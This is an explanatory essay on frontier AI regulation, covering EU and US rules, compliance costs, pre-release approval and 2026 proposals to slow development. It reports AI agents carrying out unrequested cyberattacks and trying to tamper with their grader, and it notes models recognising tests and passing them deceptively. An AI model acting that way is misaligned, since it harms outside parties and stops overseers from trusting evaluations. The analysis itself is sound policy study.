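The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are broad, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. The main ones require a developer to:

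- write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, and send it unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- examine every covered model for four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and mass manipulation;
- go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin;
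- secure the model against insiders and against a team of about ten professional hackers with €1 million and several months to spend;
- give the AI Office a detailed report by the day of release, and update it at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions;
- report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, and a death within ten.

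The breach rule covers stolen weights and a model that copies itself off the company's servers. Unlike California's rule on theft, it applies even if nobody has been hurt. The report due by the day of release must describe how the developer expects to use the model to build other models, which could give officials some warning of recursive self-improvement. But the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research gets lighter checks.

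The largest weakness is that the developer decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can criticize the developer's reasoning, but it does not approve releases. If the office agrees, the developer may also send its full report up to 15 business days late. After a release, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

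Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

### Estimates of the cost

The best-known cost figures concern the high-risk rules and come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which a consortium led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, produced for the Commission in 2021. The researchers took a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and multiplied the hours by a wage of about €32 an hour. The total was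 €29,277 a year per system, or 17 percent of the development cost. The two largest items were €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight. Many AI engineers earn far more than €32 an hour, so the actual cost for a firm with none of these measures in place may be higher.

The Commission's impact assessment estimated lower costs, partly because it left out work that careful firms would do anyway. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for the same system, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Customers would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. More recently, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems.

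Critics arrived at much larger totals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS researchers replied that the 17 percent figure was a ceiling for firms that had none of the required practices. Similarly, only a firm without a quality management system (the internal procedures the Act requires) would pay €400,000, and only in its first year. That amount matches the top estimate for setting up such a system, €330,000, plus a year's upkeep of €71,400.

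Still, the critics are right to worry about small firms. Suppose a start-up with €2 million in revenue sells one hiring tool. It sets up a quality system at the bottom of the study's range, €193,000, and spreads that over five years:

38,600 + 71,400 + 29,277 = €139,277 a year

The start-up's cost is 7 percent of its revenue, or 70 percent of its profit if its profit margin is normally 10 percent. A company with €2 billion in revenue and ten such tools needs only one quality system, so its cost per tool is less than a third of the start-up's. It pays about €403,000 in total, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. An established company might therefore welcome a rule that it complains about in public, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

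The 2021 estimates do not cover frontier models, because the EU's legislators added the chapter on those models later. A rough calculation suggests the cost is modest. If a developer employs 100 people on compliance at €300,000 each and spends another €20 million on outside testers and security, it spends €50 million a year, or half a percent of €10 billion in revenue. Ten such developers would spend €500 million a year. If each of 450 million European lives is valued at €10 million, the rules break even if they lower the annual chance of everyone in Europe dying by one in nine million. This calculation leaves out any income lost through later releases, which could exceed all the other costs combined.

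### How the pressure built

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the growth of digital technology. About 70 percent of the leading general-purpose AI models since 2017 had come from America. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators, and complained that many of these laws restrict businesses to prevent harms that may never occur. One of his examples was the AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models.

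Draghi's figures show a gap, but not that the Act caused it. The duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. He also blamed scarce capital and a divided European market, and his main remedy was €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a delay. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. Later requests covered only the high-risk rules. Draghi proposed pausing them in September, and France and Germany asked for a one-year delay in November. On November 19 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act.

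Another reason for delay was that companies were supposed to follow technical standards spelling out the high-risk rules, and those standards did not exist. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one of the standards by October 2026. The missing standards are a better argument for postponement than Draghi's, because a firm that has to guess what a rule requires may pay for the wrong tests and still break the law.

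### What the EU changed

In March 2026 the European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45 and added fixed starting dates, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The text took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The table follows the adopted text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

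| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

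The amendments leave frontier developers' duties unchanged. The only change to the chapter on those duties is that the Commission now publishes its assessment of a code of practice instead of approving the code by a formal legal act. The AI Office gained power over products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the product and impose daily penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on new frontier models. Models already on the market have a year longer (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

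The EU probably left the frontier rules intact because they already applied and most of the companies concerned had signed a code explaining how to follow them. The frontier rules also affect few firms, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses that can complain to their own governments.

For some systems, the delay to the high-risk rules will last beyond the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. Smaller firms also received permanent relief, including simpler paperwork. If the simpler procedures halve the cost of the start-up's quality system, its yearly bill falls from €139,000 to about €84,000. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo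 wants deeper cuts. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. She is right that most of the high-risk requirements remain.

### Does European regulation slow innovation?

The most striking evidence comes from an earlier EU law, the data protection regulation known as the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their exit alone did limited harm. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the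 regulation reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

Nearly every app was exposed to the regulation, so the study has no good comparison group. Some of the change may have come from other things that happened in Google's store at the time.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison, using the many French labor rules that apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. These rules give a firm with 49 employees a reason not to grow. The share of firms that patent drops sharply just below the limit, and when demand for their products rises, firms there increase their innovation less than other firms do. From these patterns, the paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5 to 6 percent. Nearly all of the loss was in minor improvements, because firms just below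 the limit still pursued inventions major enough to justify crossing it.

Both results support the critics' case against the high-risk rules, which also impose fixed costs on many small firms. The results are much weaker evidence about frontier AI. A frontier developer has already spent hundreds of millions on a model before it pays for compliance, and there are too few such companies for a wave of exits like the one among apps. A developer might stop just short of 10²⁵ operations, as French firms stop at 49 employees, but its model would then be weaker than its rivals' models. The studies also measure only lost innovation, not the harm a rule prevents. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the rule may be intended to delay it.

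Frontier developers can also respond by keeping a model out of Europe, which neither study captures. In 2024 Meta chose not to release its new image-handling Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, mainly of personal data. When a company does this because of the AI Act, Europeans lose the product while development continues elsewhere. They remain exposed to most of the danger, because an engineered virus or a model that has escaped human control would not stop at the EU's border.

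## Government approval before a model is released

Under the EU's AI Act and the American state laws, the developer decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. Pre-release approval would let a government block the release until the model passes safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for giving government this power.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if poorly designed. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported mostly disclosure laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Amodei thinks this changed with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding security flaws in software.

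### How the proposal works

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because of the spending test, it includes rich laboratories that sell nothing, while the state laws exempt them from most duties.

The developer first tests its own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes a summary of the results when it releases a more capable model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer then reads the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and publishes a review. Since companies would prefer a lenient evaluator, the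 framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

A government agency could step in if:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

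The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue instead of acting alone and barring it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

The framework doesn't define "significant", so a regulator who tolerated a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and one who tolerated a chance in a million could both claim to apply it. Aircraft designers work to a numerical standard, under which a failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can support that figure with data on each component, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI model.

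The framework also doesn't clearly require the outside evaluation to come before the release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be several months old, so a company could release a model in March and receive the review in July. This is weaker than the essay's comparison to aviation suggests, because an airline can't carry passengers in a plane that hasn't been certified. A legislature could fix this by requiring a completed evaluation before each release, but it would then have to decide how long the evaluator may take.

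Anthropic left these choices open partly because fixed rules can miss the danger. Amodei warns that minor requirements can take up 95 percent of a company's compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out of the rules. Even so, his proposal goes further than OpenAI's, which appeared eight days earlier and gives the evaluator no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

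### What American testing requires now

The United States already tests frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, runs these tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do. If CAISI finds something alarming, the agreements lead at most to "voluntary product improvements".

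President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. By its terms, this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and its tests concern only cyberattacks. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

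Developers who take part have few procedural protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's response and gives developers little ability to challenge a classified finding. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the tests. The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

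Ten days after signing the order, the administration blocked two models anyway. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch the models off for everyone. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

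According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order had prevented a disaster or taken a safe product off the market. MeriTalk reports that the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to cooperate more closely. American officials can therefore stop a release in practice, but no statute specifies which tests they should use or how quickly they must decide.

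Congress and the administration have considered several ways to fill that gap. In July the administration was weighing an independent regulator with industry input, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), comes closest to Amodei's proposal. The draft would also override state AI laws, a step Anthropic opposes unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own framework.

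### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

Any approval system will sometimes let through a dangerous product and sometimes hold back a safe one. Making the test stricter reduces the first error and increases the second. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. It will block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two thirds of the blocked models are safe. A stricter test might catch 98 percent of the dangerous models and fail 30 percent of the safe ones. It would block another 0.4 dangerous models and another 19 safe ones. The stricter test is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 48 times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

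Officials have their own reasons to prefer delaying a safe product to approving a harmful one. People injured by an approved drug know to blame the regulator, and so do their lawyers, but people harmed by a delay seldom realize that it harmed them. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer who had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

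This pressure weakens when the people waiting are organized. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the agency soon made it easier to get experimental drugs. In AI, a delay first hurts the developer, which knows what the delay costs and can afford lobbyists. An AI regulator might therefore be less cautious than the FDA, at least until the first serious accident.

### What the 1962 drug law did

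After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug works. They already had to show that it was safe, and Kelsey had used that requirement to hold thalidomide back. The new law also ended the rule that an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effects. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate that the number would hardly have fallen without the law. If the law had kept out useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have held up better once doctors had experience with them, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that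 patients had lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

Later research supports a smaller effect. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and the easy discoveries may have been running out. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain because Britain had regulated drugs more lightly in the 1960s. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research also fell in Britain, though by less, which suggests that regulation caused only part of the American decline. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug in the United States.

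Peltzman also assumed doctors would notice which drugs were useless, and they may not have. When the FDA reviewed products from before 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, including some that had been sold for decades.

The FDA's experience in the 1990s suggests that a regulator can review products faster without lowering its standard. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if faster review was to blame for every drug from the period that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe, they estimated that the loss was at most about 56,000 years. An AI regulator with enough skilled staff could do the same, though it would have to hire from the same small group of people that developers want.

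### Where AI is unlike a drug

Amodei's proposal would not require developers to prove that a model is useful, which is the most expensive requirement in drug regulation. He says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so a review has to take weeks or a few months. If a new model is worth $50 billion a year more than the one it replaces, a 30-day delay costs about $4 billion. By the break-even calculation for the American population, the delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance that everyone dies by about one in 800,000. A delay of the full 90 days in the May draft would require a reduction of about one in 270,000.

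Approving a dangerous product can also do much more harm with AI than with drugs. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and their doctors can stop prescribing it once they notice the harm. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the weapon may kill people who have never used AI, so customers can't limit the damage by being cautious or learning from experience.

A regulator can reverse a mistaken approval more easily if the developer hasn't published the model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have deleted every copy. A recall also works only if the warning comes in time. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, but if a model ended human control, regulators would no longer be able to withdraw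 it.

AI tests are also less reliable than drug trials. A drug trial tests a fixed chemical on a few thousand patients, who are usually similar to those who take it later. AI models increasingly recognize tests, and users later connect them to tools that the evaluator never saw. Approval might therefore give false confidence, especially about loss of control, because a deceptive model would have the strongest incentive to pass those tests.

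### When slow adoption is best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly industries should replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. Some industries that adopt the new technology cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that it is safe, so the best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Jones cites the paper's finding that delay can be optimal when the harm is partly irreversible.

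A simplified example shows why. Suppose a technology brings $100 billion a year in benefits for 20 years, with a 10 percent chance that it also does $500 billion of damage a year. A small, harmless trial will reveal within a year whether it does. Ignoring discounting, the expected net benefits in billions of dollars are:

| | Adopt now | Wait for the trial, then adopt only if safe |
|---|---|---|
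| Society can stop using it | 1,760 | 1,710 |
| Society cannot stop using it | 1,000 | 1,710 |

Society should adopt the technology immediately if it can stop using it later, because a bad result would then cause only one year of damage. If it can't stop, it should wait, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would show the benefits of immediate adoption exceeding the costs by $1 trillion. Waiting is better only because of what people learn from the trial. If the trial revealed nothing and society adopted the technology a year later anyway, it would gain only $950 billion.

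Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress raises the potential loss, while most of the benefits come later and will still be available after a delay. Private companies will adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries.

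These results support releasing a model in stages more than a single yes-or-no decision. A developer could first give a few trusted partners access to a hosted model, as envisaged in the June order, and widen access as evidence accumulates. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it should face the strictest test. The model behind these results assumes that learning comes with time, but safety evidence about AI comes only if someone does the tests.

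### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of proposals like Amodei's suspect that an established company wants rules its competitors can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to "lock in its own dominance". A 1990 study of drug regulation gives the suspicion some support. Thomas found that stricter FDA rules had devastated research productivity at small drug companies, while large companies suffered much less and gained more from reduced competition than they lost.

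The thresholds partly address this objection, since a start-up that earns $20 million and spends $100 million on research would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. But a growing company would face the full set of duties just as it became a serious rival, and it would have less experience with evaluators than Anthropic has. Established developers could also shape the tests around their own methods. Since the field has few qualified evaluators, a newcomer might have to wait behind companies that evaluators already know.

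Anthropic's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. The power to block releases would apply first to the company with the most capable models, which may be Anthropic, and a competitor could benefit from every week of delay. Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's safety review. An AI regulator that relied on developers for its staff, tests and data would face the same danger, and Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding for evaluators would remove only part of it.

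A government could also abuse the power for political ends. Just Security reports speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out in June, months after the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. An agency that can hold back a product worth billions can punish a company for its politics without admitting it. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and let courts review its use. Those limits would have given Anthropic more protection than it had on June 12, so even people who distrust the government have a reason to want a statute that includes them.

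Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, would be harder to approve under Anthropic's test, which is whether a model is dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account". A company that hosts its model can monitor users and block requests for help with weapons, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove such protections. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable hosted model passes, and above some level of ability no open-weight model from a covered developer would pass. Users would then lose free models, some of them harmless, as start-ups would have under SB 1047, and would depend more on the few companies that sell access.

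An American agency also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model a few months later. If that happens, the rule only delays the risk by those months, which is useful if officials use the time to strengthen defenses.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI model can do harm before it is released. Thieves could steal it, it could escape its developer's control, or it could help build a successor that its developer doesn't understand. Aviation regulators can wait until a manufacturer wants to sell a plane, because a plane in a hangar endangers almost nobody.

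Anthropic's framework partly covers internal models. Developers must include in their six-monthly risk reports any internal model substantially riskier than those available to the public, and they must protect their models' weights. The framework lets an agency block "deployment", a word it also uses for internal use, but it doesn't specify whether the agency could stop a company from running a model for its own research. The voluntary federal scheme applies only once a developer plans to share a model with outsiders.

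Requiring approval at release may even widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see. A developer that has to wait three months for approval can use the model internally, and if the model is good at AI research, the next one will arrive sooner. Strict approval could therefore delay customers' access substantially while recursive self-improvement continued at full speed. To prevent that, a government would have to limit development itself, which Amodei came to support later in 2026.

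## The 2026 plan to slow frontier development

Approval at release still lets a company keep improving its models in private. In June 2026, some AI company leaders began to propose limits on development itself. They call this pacing because development would continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Meanwhile, models were improving faster than before. By early December, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators watch its work, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a common limit on training, and four consumers had sued both companies over the idea of pacing.

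### Three statements in four months

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes how much of the company's research its Claude models were already doing. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also repeatedly tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still chose which problems to work on, but Anthropic warned that AI able to design its own successor might arrive before most institutions were ready.

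Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expected that pausing alone would mostly just change who was in the lead.

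In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

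In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to tamper with the system grading their work. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

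His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
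- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is a commitment. The table separates the commitments in each statement from its proposals for others.

| | Promised | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Research on how to verify a slowdown, and a conditional expectation of joining one | That policymakers, researchers and other companies join talks on coordination |
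| Employees, July | Nothing | That the US government support work on the tools for pacing |
| Amodei, September | Access for embedded evaluators | That governments require the same of other developers, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments negotiate globally |

None of these promises obliges a company to train any model later than it had planned.

### What an embedded evaluator can do

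Embedded evaluators could still see models that a company uses only for its own research, which pre-release approval does not cover. They could also tell whether a company that claimed to have slowed down really had. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic had already tried something similar. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

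The evaluators disagreed with part of the report that Anthropic, their host, published in August on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible when developers are competing, and publishing the details could even have undermined the effort to slow development.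 METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

Bank supervisors don't face this problem in the same form, because they work for the state and can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. A law could make this access routine by giving officials every unredacted report, much as the EU's code of practice does with safety frameworks.

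### Why each company races

A simple example shows why companies that would all prefer to slow down may still race. Suppose two equal companies, A and B, will divide $1 trillion of future profit. If they move at the same speed, each gets $500 billion. If only one slows down, the faster company gets $800 billion and the slower one $200 billion. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10 percent if both slow down, 25 percent if only one does, and 30 percent if neither does. Multiplying each company's profit by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these expected payoffs in billions of dollars, with A's first:

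| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 450, 450 | 150, 600 |
| **A races** | 600, 150 | 350, 350 |

If B slows, A gets 600 by racing and 450 by slowing. If B races, A gets 350 by racing and 150 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 350 each, although each would get 450 if both slowed. A company that slowed down alone would give up $200 billion to lower the risk by 5 percentage points.

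Appeals to conscience have not overcome this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

Verification changes the payoffs because it lets a company respond to cheating. Suppose inspectors quickly discover that A has started racing, and B then races too. A's short head start might raise its share of the profit from $500 billion to $520 billion, but A would face the 30 percent risk. Its expected payoff would be 0.7 × $520 billion, or $364 billion, which is less than the $450 billion it gets by keeping its word. Cheating would pay only if A could raise its share above about $643 billion before B reacted, so the inspectors don't have to catch everything immediately.

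However, verification does not start a slowdown, because A should still race if it expects B to race from the first day. Anthropic's June statement likewise makes the company's own slowdown depend on what the others do.

A government rule can solve both problems. In this example, a penalty of more than $200 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety plan is $1 million, so a realistic rule would have to forbid the training run or the sale of the resulting model instead of relying on fines.

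The example also assumes that both companies believe slowing down makes them much safer. A company that thinks the risk is 2 percent at any speed expects $490 billion whether both race or both slow down. It gains nothing from an agreement and loses a chance to pull ahead, so verification alone won't persuade it to join.

### How rivals replied

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, both initially responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Two days after it appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Demis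 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said before the essay appeared that he supported having the ability to slow down. A Google scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier* named him as one of its prominent backers.

These replies matter because each company needs to expect that the others will join. But they are weak evidence of what a company will do, because even a company that intends to race has a reason to speak in favor of slowing down. In the payoff table, it gains $250 billion if its rival slows down.

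### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms for most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreement between companies to stop developing and releasing products would look very much like an agreement to limit output.

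Even a court that weighed benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on price competition between members by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition is good for the public. Felstead allows that a court might treat AI differently, since most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

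In the example above, commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a slowdown last by keeping both companies honest, but they would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed. Each company can legally slow down by itself, but that achieves little. Felstead discusses a compromise in which every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests decide when work must pause. He thinks this is easier to defend, though still risky because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. Having one organization supply embedded evaluators to every developer would come close to this compromise if the evaluators' findings triggered pauses.

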